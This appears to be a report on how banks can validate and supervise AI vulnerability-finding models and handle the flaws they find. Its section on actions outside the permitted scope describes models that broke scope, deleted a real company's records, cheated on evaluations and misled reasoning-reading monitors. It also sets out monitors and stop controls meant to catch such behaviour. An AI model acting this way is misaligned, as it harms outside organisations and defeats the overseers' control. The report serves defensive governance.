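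The testers must be skilled and, as under DORA, independent. If a bank finds a material weakness in its controls that it doesn't expect to fix promptly, it must tell APRA within ten business days. A bank that starts using the tool may therefore have more to report, at least at first. APRA should not treat a rise in such reports as proof that the bank's security has got worse, because the bank may just be finding weaknesses it had previously missed.

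Australia's operational risk standard, CPS 230, has applied since July 2025 and requires banks to set tolerances for disruption to critical operations, including payments. As in Britain, each bank chooses its own limits, but they must cover data loss and minimum service levels as well as how long a disruption lasts. An agent that corrupted an hour of transactions could exceed the data limit even if the system never went down. If a disruption exceeds any of these limits, the bank must notify APRA within 24 hours. The standard also covers material suppliers, which could include the AI laboratory if the bank came to depend on it.

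### Hong Kong

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's August 2024 circular on generative AI deals with protecting customers, so it has little bearing on a tool that customers never use. The authority's general guidance is more relevant. It wanted banks to be operationally resilient by 31 May 2026, which includes setting tolerances for disruption similar to Britain's. Banks with higher cyber risk also undergo simulated attacks based on intelligence about real threats. Searching source code would not replace these attacks or DORA's threat-led tests.

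### The regimes compared

| | Is the tool a "model"? | Is the text binding? | Does it address agents? | What must the bank test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Probably, at banks with approved capital models | SS1/23 no; impact tolerance rules yes | Not in SS1/23 | The tool itself, under SS1/23; the ability to stay within impact tolerances |
| Canada | Yes, from May 2027 | No, but it can affect a bank's rating | Autonomy affects the risk rating | The tool itself, under E-23; systems and defences, under B-13 |
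| Singapore | The draft covers all AI | Draft guidelines no; technology risk notice yes | Yes, in the draft | The AI before deployment, under the draft |
| Australia | Irrelevant | Yes | No | Security controls, under CPS 234; continuity plans, under CPS 230 |
| Hong Kong | Irrelevant to the resilience guidance | No | No | Ability to stay within tolerances; simulated attacks at higher-risk banks |

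## How can a bank check that the tool works and stays within its limits?

A bank can measure how many of a vulnerability-hunting model's findings are real and how many known flaws it catches, and can roughly estimate how many flaws it misses. Showing that the model stays within its limits is harder, because violations are rare in ordinary use and even hundreds of clean test runs are weak evidence. The bank therefore has to rely mainly on barriers that would hold if the model went beyond its instructions.

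### Why ordinary validation fits badly

If a lending model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default within a year, the bank can count the defaults a year later and see how far off the prediction was. This is back-testing, a common form of the outcomes analysis that SR 26-2 describes. The bank has no similar count for checking a model that hunts for security flaws. If the model reports no flaws in a payments program, the program may be sound, or it may contain a flaw that stays hidden for decades, as one in OpenBSD did.

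A conventional lending model also gives the same answer each time it gets the same application. Mythos Preview, by contrast, completed the AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version completed it six times, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference could be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time.

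Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, traces part of the public disagreement about Mythos to two versions of the model having the same name. Some testers had measured an early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing members received a much stronger one. Because one product name can cover different versions, a bank's validation record should identify the exact version that staff tested, the harness around it and any safeguards the supplier had switched on.

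### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the tool's findings that are real flaws. A bank can calculate it from its engineers' daily work. If they check 200 findings and confirm 150, precision is 75%. They should check a random sample that includes low-ranked findings. Anthropic's figure of about 90% covers only serious-looking findings that reviewers had assessed, so it may not apply to other findings.

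Precision depends on the code as well as the tool. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, one real, low-severity flaw and four false alarms. That is a precision of only 20%, although the maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were. They had already used earlier tools to remove most of the flaws a model could find, so even four false alarms outnumbered the real flaws. If a bank runs the tool every month, precision will probably fall as the bank repairs its code, so a fall alone does not show that the tool has got worse.

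Recall is the share of the software's flaws that the tool finds. To measure it, the bank needs code whose flaws it already knows, so staff plant some in a copy of the software. If they plant 50 and the tool finds 40, recall is 80%. With so few flaws, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

Staff should keep the list of planted flaws somewhere the model cannot reach. A model that found the list would get a perfect score without searching any code, and in July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

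The planted flaws should also be new to the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can exploit known flaws, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, but the model may also have learned about the older ones in training. ExploitBench tests exploitation, so these scores don't directly measure recall, but a bank that planted famous old flaws could similarly overestimate its tool's recall.

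A bank can run a better test using flaws it has already repaired in its own software. It can restore a private program to the version before a recent repair and see whether the tool finds the flaw that staff fixed. The model is unlikely to have seen that code. But somebody managed to find these flaws, so the tool's recall (the share of flaws it finds) is probably higher on them than on flaws nobody has found. Planted flaws have a similar weakness. The consultancy Booz Allen uses planted flaws in a small section of code as its easy test of a model, and unknown flaws in a large section as its difficult one.

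Recall also depends on how many times the bank runs the tool. If a single run has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, ten independent runs have a 97% chance. More runs will not help, however, if the model cannot recognise that kind of flaw at all. A bank should measure recall with the number of runs it normally does, because recall over a hundred runs is a poor guide to recall over two.

### Estimating what two searches missed

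A bank can estimate how many unknown flaws remain by having two teams search the same code separately and checking how far their results overlap. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking a catch, releasing it and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose the tool finds 120 real flaws in a payments system, a human team finds 60, and 40 flaws are on both lists. The tool found 40 of the people's 60 flaws, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws in the system, its 120 are two-thirds of the total:

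Estimated total = 120 × 60 / 40 = 180

Together the searches found 120 + 60 − 40 = 140 different flaws, so about 40 remain unseen.

This estimate is too low when both searches mostly find the easy flaws, as they usually will. Imagine that the system really contains 260 flaws:

| | In the system | Tool finds | People find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 80 | 60 | 48 | 36 |
| Hard flaws | 180 | 60 | 12 | 4 |
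| Total | 260 | 120 | 60 | 40 |

The bank gets the same counts as before (120, 60 and 40), so it again estimates that 40 flaws remain. In fact, 120 remain, and 112 of them are hard.

The formula works if the bank applies it to each group separately, which gives 80 easy flaws (60 × 48 / 36) and 180 hard ones (60 × 12 / 4). Nobody knows in advance which flaws are hard to find, but staff can group them by type or by part of the system. The groups soon become too small to give reliable estimates. If six hard flaws, rather than four, had by chance been on both lists, the estimate would have been 120.

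Some errors make the estimate too high. If the tool reads source code while people attack the running system, they will tend to find different kinds of flaw, so their findings will overlap little. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If 12 of the tool's 120 findings were false, the estimate would fall to 108 × 60 / 40 = 162. The bank should count only confirmed findings and keep each team from seeing the other's list. A second AI model would be cheaper than a human team, but two models may well miss the same flaws. When both searches use similar methods on the same code, the bank should treat the estimate as a minimum.

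### What the 2026 tests show about a bank's own systems

Published tests can help a bank choose a tool, but most don't measure recall (the share of real flaws a tool finds) on private code. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, and most of them test whether a model can build a working exploit. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

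The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws was weaker. High and critical vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing probably also brought a surge in spending on the search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and ranking its findings better.

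Both advantages would save a bank's engineers time, because a working exploit quickly shows whether a finding is real. But the bank can't learn from them how many flaws the model misses. Several of the benchmarks also use popular public software, such as a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, while much of a bank's most important code is private and old.

Companies in Glasswing have praised the models but given few figures. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, reported few false alarms. Epoch AI's review gives no false-alarm rate for any of the three, so a bank has little to compare its own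 tool's precision with.

A British government pilot is closer to what a bank would do. In the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre describes a month in which teams from nine public organisations ran frontier models on their own published code. They recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each. The organisations have fixed all the critical ones. Some other findings mattered less because existing safeguards covered them. A model reading only the code could easily miss those safeguards.

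The teams designed their own methods. One ran each program through six AI stages, each challenging the output of the one before, and then had a person check every line of the result. Another ran conventional scanners first and used a model to examine the results. The centre concluded that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model, and that the models produced findings far faster than people could check them. A bank should therefore measure precision and recall for its whole process, including the human checks. The centre doesn't state how many of the 407 findings were false, so the £32 figure is the cost per suspected flaw, and the cost per real flaw was higher.

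Tests on real products suggest that even the strongest models miss a lot. In FrontierCyber, the security company Irregular gives models goals to achieve against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had success rates between 14% and 17% on the three lower levels. Astra's better result on hard challenges than on medium ones may be chance, or people and models may find different things difficult. Either way, a bank should not assume that a tool that has caught a subtle flaw has also caught the obvious ones.

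AISI's December test is more useful for judging a bank's barriers than for judging its code searches. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a company network called Zero Energy, which took five months to build and secure. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also took over the network in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin gives the median time and cost as 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

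Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test had no defenders or safeguards, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a bank's staff would fail to notice such an intruder, or that the public version would behave the same way. But it is a strong warning about test networks. If a bank's isolated test network contained GPT-5.6 Sol, that is no evidence that it would contain the same supplier's next model.

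### Evidence of actions outside the permitted scope

A model that can break out of a test network may never try to. The best evidence on whether models try comes from their developers' own tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind an access restriction and getting round limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

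The cases that Anthropic described in detail arose in ordinary work, such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as instructed and worked round the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic calls this persistence, and it presents a difficulty for a bank because a model also needs persistence to be good at finding vulnerabilities. The bank wants the model to keep attacking the log-in page on the test network, but to stop at once if the only way forward leads to another machine.

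Anthropic considers those cases far less severe than four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In one incident it attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and deleted records. In another, a research model stopped when it identified its target as real.

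In July, Anthropic blamed operational errors and thought a prompt stating which systems were in scope might have prevented everything, The Decoder reported. By September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic also blamed the models for recklessness and for interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue.

Its experiments suggest how much written instructions can achieve. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. With Claude Mythos 5, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later test whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to real systems,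 because in every case the newer models had first stated that the environment was a simulation.

These high rates come from situations designed to elicit this behavior. In ordinary use, Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the company's safety report on the model. But a long run may contain a thousand responses. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of including an attempt, the upper limit of that rate, nearly one in ten such runs would include at least one.

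Suppliers' general assurances are a poor substitute for tests. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra as excelling at "respecting task boundaries", but Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers found it went beyond its permitted scope. AISI found that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

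AISI, which has more experience of testing frontier models than most banks, has also had problems. In one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm and concluded that the model had not escaped its sandbox, the closed test environment, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

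### How many clean runs are enough?

Running the tool many times and counting violations is unlikely to settle whether it stays within its limits. If a bank sees no violations in a number of independent runs, the highest violation rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of runs. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%.

The rates that matter may be much lower. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or roughly one run in 23,500. A bank would need about 70,000 runs without an incident to show that its own rate was lower, and it would have to start again when the supplier changed the model.

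A more efficient test recreates the conditions in which violations tend to happen. Staff give the model a task that it cannot complete within its permitted scope, and place a decoy machine that the bank owns just outside that scope. The model should stop and report the problem. Anthropic has added a similar exercise to the tests it runs before each release. If the model tries to access the decoy even once in 20 attempts, the test has exposed a failure that thousands of routine runs might have missed. Twenty clean attempts are weaker evidence that the model will stay within its limits, particularly if it recognises the exercise as a test.

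### Controls a supervisor could ask to see

The evidence favours controls that work even if the model misbehaves. Anand and colleagues report that examiners ask banks how they control autonomous systems, and records like those in the second column below would also help a bank answer. A supervisor should expect more of these records for uses that rank high on the OCC's risk tiers or the bank's own.

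| Control | Evidence the bank could show | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | A page naming the permitted systems and actions, with an instruction to stop if the task cannot be done within them | The model may misread or disregard it |
| Separate credentials | A list of what the tool's accounts can open, and proof that they fail elsewhere | A software flaw may let the model in without a log-in |
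| Test copies | Results from staff who recently tried to get out of the test network | A stronger model may find a route that staff missed |
| Logs | Commands and connections, stored where the model cannot alter them | Staff may not read them in time |
| Approval before risky actions | The number of requests and refusals, and the time spent on each | Reviewers may approve without thinking |
| A tested stop | The date of the last drill and how long the stop took | Damage may come before the stop |
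| Re-testing after each change | Results for the old and new versions on the same tests | The supplier may not announce every change |

A written scope is the easiest of these to provide and is clearly worthwhile, since none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. The bank should also enforce the scope in the network. If it permits three machines, the firewall should refuse connections to every other address. Staff should test this from inside the container before each series of runs, because in all four incidents the written instructions did not match the actual connections.

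Logs are useful only if a person or a program acts on them. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company did not identify it until August. A bank can detect such incidents sooner with a simple rule, requiring no AI, that raises an alarm at any attempted connection outside the permitted list.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tried monitors that read this reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably. A bank should therefore judge a run mainly by its commands and their targets, and less by the model's explanation.

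The tool should stop automatically when it breaks its limits, because a run can last well beyond one analyst's shift. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop that the company has since built. If a classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A bank could have its firewall alarm trigger the same response. In a drill, staff should start a harmless but forbidden connection without warning the people on duty, and time how long every process takes to end.

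To keep re-testing manageable, the bank should use a standard set of tests: the planted flaws, the impossible task and the stop drill. It should repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model or its filters, or the bank changes the harness or the tool's permissions. If the score drops, staff should repeat the test before blaming the new version. With 50 planted flaws, a fall in recall from 80% to 70% means five fewer flaws found, which could easily be chance. But a single attempt to reach the decoy should be enough to suspend the new version until staff understand what happened.

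### Can people approve so many actions?

Suppose the bank runs 100 copies of the model overnight, and each needs approval for 50 actions. That makes 5,000 requests. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can review 240 in an eight-hour shift, so the bank would need 21 reviewers.

Human approval can still work if the bank first cuts the number of requests. On a disposable copy with no real data and no outside connection, the model can try almost anything without approval. The network can block everything outside the scope, with no option for a person to approve it. People then make only the serious decisions, such as whether to allow an exploit that might crash a live system.

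Software can filter the remaining requests, though not perfectly. Anthropic tested the classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product and found that they would have stopped two of its three main incidents. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the missed incident is a reason not to let a classifier approve irreversible actions on its own. If the classifier referred 1% of the 5,000 requests to a person, they would have 50 decisions to make, or 100 minutes' work.

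Reviewers should see a command and its target before they see the model's justification. When Anthropic showed individual results from the Mythos 5 incident to fresh copies of the same model, without the history of the run, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the systems were real. A run's history may well influence people in the same way. Someone should also review whole runs from time to time, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to harm, and a reviewer who sees each step alone will miss it.

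A bank can test its reviewers much as it tests the tool. It can mix in requests that a reviewer should refuse, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20 on a day with 30 requests but only 9 out of 20 on a day with 300, then 300 is too many for the reviewer to check reliably. The bank can then hire more reviewers, run fewer copies of the model, or reduce what the model is allowed to do.

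## What must a bank do with the flaws the tool finds?

A bank must repair the real flaws in order of risk, protect the systems it can't repair yet, and keep a record that lets a supervisor follow its decisions. Neither US nor EU law sets a number of days for repairs, and a bank doesn't have to file an incident report for a flaw that nobody has used. But once a bank has confirmed a flaw, it can't blame bad luck if someone later uses that flaw to break in.

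### From report to repair

Suppose the model examines a bank's online banking service and reports that a malformed request lets a stranger skip the password check. It also supplies code that exploits the flaw.

An engineer runs the code on a test copy. If nothing happens, the finding may be a false alarm, and the engineer closes it and records why. If the code works, the engineer checks which live systems run the same version and whether anything in front of them would block the request.

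The bank can then rank the flaw by who can reach it and how much harm they could do with it. The log-in flaw ranks near the top on both counts, while the same mistake in a training site that only staff can open ranks near the bottom. JPMorganChase's public advice on cyber defence, *Fortifying the enterprise*, recommends repairing known flaws in order of criticality, starting with internet-facing systems.

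A flaw deep inside the payments system is harder to rank. Outsiders can't reach it directly, but an intruder who got in some other way could use it, and these models are good at combining minor flaws into a serious attack. A bank should therefore rank the routes an attacker could take as well as individual flaws. If six routes to the payments system pass through one minor flaw in a file server, repairing that flaw closes all six.

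The tool's severity rating is only a starting point. Anthropic reported that, by late May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, but agreed with that rating for only 1,094. They judged the rest, nearly a third, to be less serious.

A patch for the log-in check might take weeks to write and test. Meanwhile, the bank can add a rule to its web application firewall, a filter in front of the website, to reject the malformed request. JPMorgan recommends such filters as temporary protection during repairs, according to the security vendor Zafran's *JPMorgan's Mythos memo is the one you should actually read*. An attacker may still find a variation that the rule doesn't match, so the rule needs an expiry date. Some software is so old that its maker no longer issues patches. Reuters reported that banks were under pressure from Mythos to upgrade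 such technology. Until they do, they can only isolate it.

Before release, staff should check that the patch stops the exploit and obvious variations on it, and that customers can still log in. Afterwards, they should check that every machine received the patch, since a forgotten backup server would still be vulnerable.

The record for the examiner can be a short list of when the finding arrived, who confirmed it, how it was ranked and why, any temporary protection, the date of the patch, and the result of the final test. EU law requires much of this. The Commission's 2024 regulation on ICT risk, which supplements DORA, requires banks to record the vulnerabilities they detect, monitor the repairs, set deadlines for patches, and have a procedure for escalating missed deadlines. US federal rules contain nothing so specific, but a bank without a record would struggle to defend how it ranked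 its flaws.

### What happens when repairs fall behind

Suppose a bank's engineers confirm 400 findings a month and can repair 250. The queue grows by 150 a month:

Open after six months = 6 × (400 − 250) = 900

If the bank repairs flaws in the order they arrive, the last one in line has to wait for the whole queue:

Wait = 900 / 250 = 3.6 months

Now suppose that 40 of each month's 400 flaws are critical. The table compares two ways of working through the same queue.

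| After six months | In order of arrival | Critical flaws first |
|---|---|---|
| Open flaws | 900 | 900 |
| Critical flaws among them | About 90 | Almost none |
| Wait for the newest critical flaw | 3.6 months | About 5 days at most |
| Wait for the newest lesser flaw | 3.6 months | 4.3 months |

The engineers need the five days to repair a month's 40 critical flaws if all of them arrive together. The lesser flaws wait longer because the engineers can make only 210 other repairs a month, so 900 lesser flaws take about 4.3 months.

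Ranking the flaws makes the queue much less dangerous but no shorter. The benefit depends on staff ranking them correctly. If they wrongly rate four of the 40 critical flaws as minor each month, those flaws will join the slow queue, and about ten misrated flaws will still be open after six months.

To clear the 900 over the following six months while new findings keep arriving, the bank would need to repair 550 a month, more than twice its capacity. It could hire more engineers. Grouping findings that share a fix is cheaper where it works, because one update to a shared code library may close dozens of them. If its engineers can't keep up, a bank could also sensibly run the tool less often on unimportant software, as long as it keeps searching the systems that matter most.

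### The load on banks so far

The largest banks have added many people to this work. "We have, I think, hundreds of people doing it full time now," JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon said in May, according to The Next Web. Several banks with access to Mythos had set up secretive internal teams to sort and patch what it found. Bank of America later brought in 1,000 outside contractors.

Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026) reports that after several weeks of testing, some of the first panic inside the big banks had given way to "a long to-do list", so US supervisors paused some cyber examinations. At the same May event, Dimon said that companies once had "a week or two" to install a patch, and he agreed that patching now has to be faster than ever (Fortune, 2026). In Europe, ING told S&P Global that it was reviewing how it manages vulnerabilities to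 fix them sooner after discovery, even though it had no direct access to the model.

The figures of 400 and 250 above are only illustrative, because none of this shows how many flaws any bank has open. Some evidence suggests that companies can repair their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product that uses a weaker model, its customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Those customers controlled the code they were fixing, as a bank does with the software it writes.

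### Why an open flaw looks different once the bank knows

A bank that tested its software sensibly and still missed a flaw probably hasn't been imprudent. But once it confirms the flaw, each further week of delay in addressing it results from someone's decision or failure to decide, and the bank's own records show when that happened.

That record helps an OCC or FDIC examiner, who generally must show imprudent conduct and foreseeable financial harm before issuing a matter requiring attention. The examiner can also cite the annual breach report from the telecoms company Verizon. For the first time in the report's 19 years, unpatched software was hackers' most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords, according to American Banker's *Cyber criminals are moving faster than banks or regulators* (2026).

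Delaying a patch can be prudent. Suppose two banks each leave the log-in flaw unpatched for 60 days. The first blocks the malformed request on the first day, rejects two patches that break the service, and has a senior manager approve the extra time. At the second, nobody opens the ticket. An examiner would have little to criticise at the first bank and a strong case against the second.

A US examiner cares less about the number of open flaws than about the harm they could cause. Five hundred old but minor flaws would rarely threaten material financial harm, unless an attacker could combine them. A euro-area bank has less discretion, because DORA requires it to deal with every issue its tests reveal, however small.

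All this gives a bank a weak reason not to run the tool, since a bank that never runs it has no list of flaws to answer for. The reason is weak because US and EU rules both require banks to test their defences, and an attacker with a similar model may find the flaws anyway. But supervisors would strengthen the incentive to avoid the tool if they treated a long list as a sign of bad security.

### When a flaw becomes an incident

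The US deadline comes from a binding rule, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). Under the rule, an event, including a near-miss, is a computer-security incident only if it does actual harm, such as exposing or corrupting data or making a system unavailable.

A bank must report an incident if it has materially disrupted or degraded any of the following, or is reasonably likely to:

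- the bank's ability to carry out its operations or serve a material portion of its customers
- a business line whose failure would cost the bank as a whole a material loss of revenue, profit or franchise value
- operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability.

The bank must tell its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and within 36 hours of determining that such an incident has occurred. The agencies allow a reasonable time after the incident starts to make that determination. A telephone call or email is enough. A bank that is unsure can report with little risk, because the agencies generally don't expect to act against a bank that reports by mistake.

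DORA's reports are more demanding and have three stages. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the time limits. The first report is due within four hours of the bank classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank became aware of it, according to the text in Springlex's *Time limits for the initial notification* (2025). If the bank recognises the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that point. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

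A separate EU regulation defines a "major" incident. The incident must affect critical services, which include any system that supports a critical or important function. It must also either involve successful malicious access that may lead to data losses, or cross at least two other thresholds. Those thresholds include more than two hours' downtime for a critical function and effects on more than 10% of the service's clients.

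| Case | US 36-hour notice | DORA report |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finds a flaw that nobody has used | No, because there is no actual harm | No, though the bank may report a significant cyber threat voluntarily |
| Engineers discover that an intruder used the flaw in March | Only if the intrusion has caused material disruption or is reasonably likely to | Yes, if the access may lead to data losses |
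| The tool takes payments down for five hours | Yes, if a material portion of customers lose service | Yes, if it crosses two thresholds, such as downtime and clients affected |

The second case is the easiest to overlook. When engineers confirm a serious flaw, they should search old logs for signs that somebody has already used it. If they find that an intruder copied customer records in March and left, the bank has had an incident, but perhaps not a disruption that triggers the 36-hour notice. The US guidance on unauthorised access to customer information would still require the bank to tell its regulator as soon as possible. Under DORA, the 24 hours run from when the bank learned of the intrusion, not from March.

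The outage in the third case can still be reportable even though the bank caused it. The US agencies rejected requests to exclude accidents and outages of less than 48 hours, and they give a failed system change that cuts off customers and staff as an example of a reportable incident.

If a tool stops payments at 10:00 on Monday at a bank that has to report under both regimes, and staff conclude at 14:00 that the incident meets both tests, the first DORA report is due by 18:00 that day and the US notice by 02:00 on Wednesday. If the bank sends the DORA report at 18:00, the intermediate report is due by 18:00 on Thursday. New York's Department of Financial Services allows the banks it supervises 72 hours from their determination.

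Many smaller banks depend on a core provider that may run the tool on software they all share. Under the US rule, a provider must alert each affected bank as soon as possible if it determines that an incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, its service for four hours or more. The rule exempts testing that the provider announced in advance, unless the testing exceeds what it announced.

### Flaws in other people's software

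A bank's tool will also find flaws in software that the bank uses but didn't write. The finder usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and giving it time to prepare a patch before publishing the flaw. Anthropic's policy follows the industry convention of publishing 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.

Software makers have been struggling to keep up with the flaws reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some of the volunteers who maintain these projects asked Anthropic to slow down. Five months into Project Glasswing, VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted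 202 repaired flaws and another 2,096 that Anthropic had reported but that had no confirmed fix. The count of repairs is probably too low, because some projects patch flaws without announcing it, but not by enough to alter the conclusion that repairs lag far behind reports.

A spokesperson for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told S&P Global that existing approaches to disclosure and patching could become "structurally inadequate". A bank may know about a dangerous flaw in its own systems for months before the maker supplies a patch. In the meantime it can write its own patch if the software is open source, but it usually can't patch commercial software and has to rely on firewalls, isolation or switching off the affected feature.

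The bank should also agree with the AI laboratory on which of them will report each flaw to the software's maker, because duplicate reports waste overworked maintainers' time. Since May, Glasswing's terms have let members share findings with outsiders.

Reuters reported that large US banks have been passing on what they learn to smaller banks that lack the model. This helps most when the banks run the same software, but each recipient could leak the flaw. If a bank told 100 others about an unpatched flaw and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. It is safer to share the affected product's name and a temporary protection first, and to hold back the exploit.

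### Protecting the list

As the backlog of open flaws grows, the list becomes more useful to a thief, and more people need to see parts of it. Engineers usually receive repair jobs through a ticketing system that much of the technology department can read. A bank that hires hundreds of contractors may be giving them access too.

One remedy is to use the ticket to tell an engineer which file to change, and to keep the exploit in a separate store that only a few people can open. Staff can delete the exploit after the final test unless they want it for later tests. The tool needs similar care. The council that coordinates US bank examinations wants controls on scanning tools to prevent unauthorised use, including separation of duties. The State of Nebraska quotes this guidance to banks.

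### Can supervisors keep the list safe?

Examiners may want to see the open flaws, but banks have reason to hesitate to show them. The OCC discovered a breach of its own systems on 11 February 2025, and Sagalow (2025) reported that the breach had undermined banks' trust in the agency. The intruders got access to highly sensitive information about the financial condition of the institutions the OCC supervises, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). The Treasury had found an incident in its systems two months before the OCC's discovery.

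In February 2026 an outside researcher reported another flaw, in BankNet, the OCC's portal for dealing with banks. The OCC fixed it the next day and said at the time that it had found no unauthorised access by third parties to confidential bank information. The Federal Reserve Board's inspector general lowered the rating of the Board's information security programme in 2025 and found gaps in how the Board protects examination material, according to National Mortgage News' *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs*.

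Banks and other financial firms want supervisors to meet the standards they enforce. In a joint letter in June 2025, MFA, which represents investment funds, and other trade groups suggested that the examiners who review banks' cyber defences should also review the agencies' own systems (MFA, 2025).

On 16 July 2026 the three banking agencies responded with a joint statement. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) explains that examiners may now read highly sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to agency systems. They may also view it on the bank's systems or accept a summary. The bank is responsible for identifying what is highly sensitive and raising any concerns with the examiner in charge. The approach also covers community banks, according to the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly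 Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026).

Trade groups went further a week later. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) calls for banks to show lists of vulnerabilities only through systems they control, and to withhold penetration test results entirely where an attacker could do serious damage with them. Such data could give attackers a roadmap into a bank, according to PYMNTS's *BPI Urges New Safeguards for Sharing Sensitive Financial Data With Regulators*.

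The first request is reasonable, but the second goes too far if it means examiners never see the results. Examiners can't judge whether a bank repairs its flaws from a summary the bank wrote, and the agencies insist on access throughout an examination. A better arrangement would be for the examiner to pick 20 findings from the list and watch an engineer at the bank run each exploit against the patched software, so that no exploit leaves the building.

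The agencies also promised to tell a bank about any material breach of its supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it. The 72 hours start only once the agency knows which bank the information belongs to and has a reasonable basis to believe that somebody has compromised it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal banking agencies adopt coordinated approach to protect highly sensitive information* (2026). The promise is also subject to "applicable legal considerations", which the agencies don't define. Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that the agencies' promise is "in a memo nobody can enforce", while the banks' 36-hour duty is in a codified rule.

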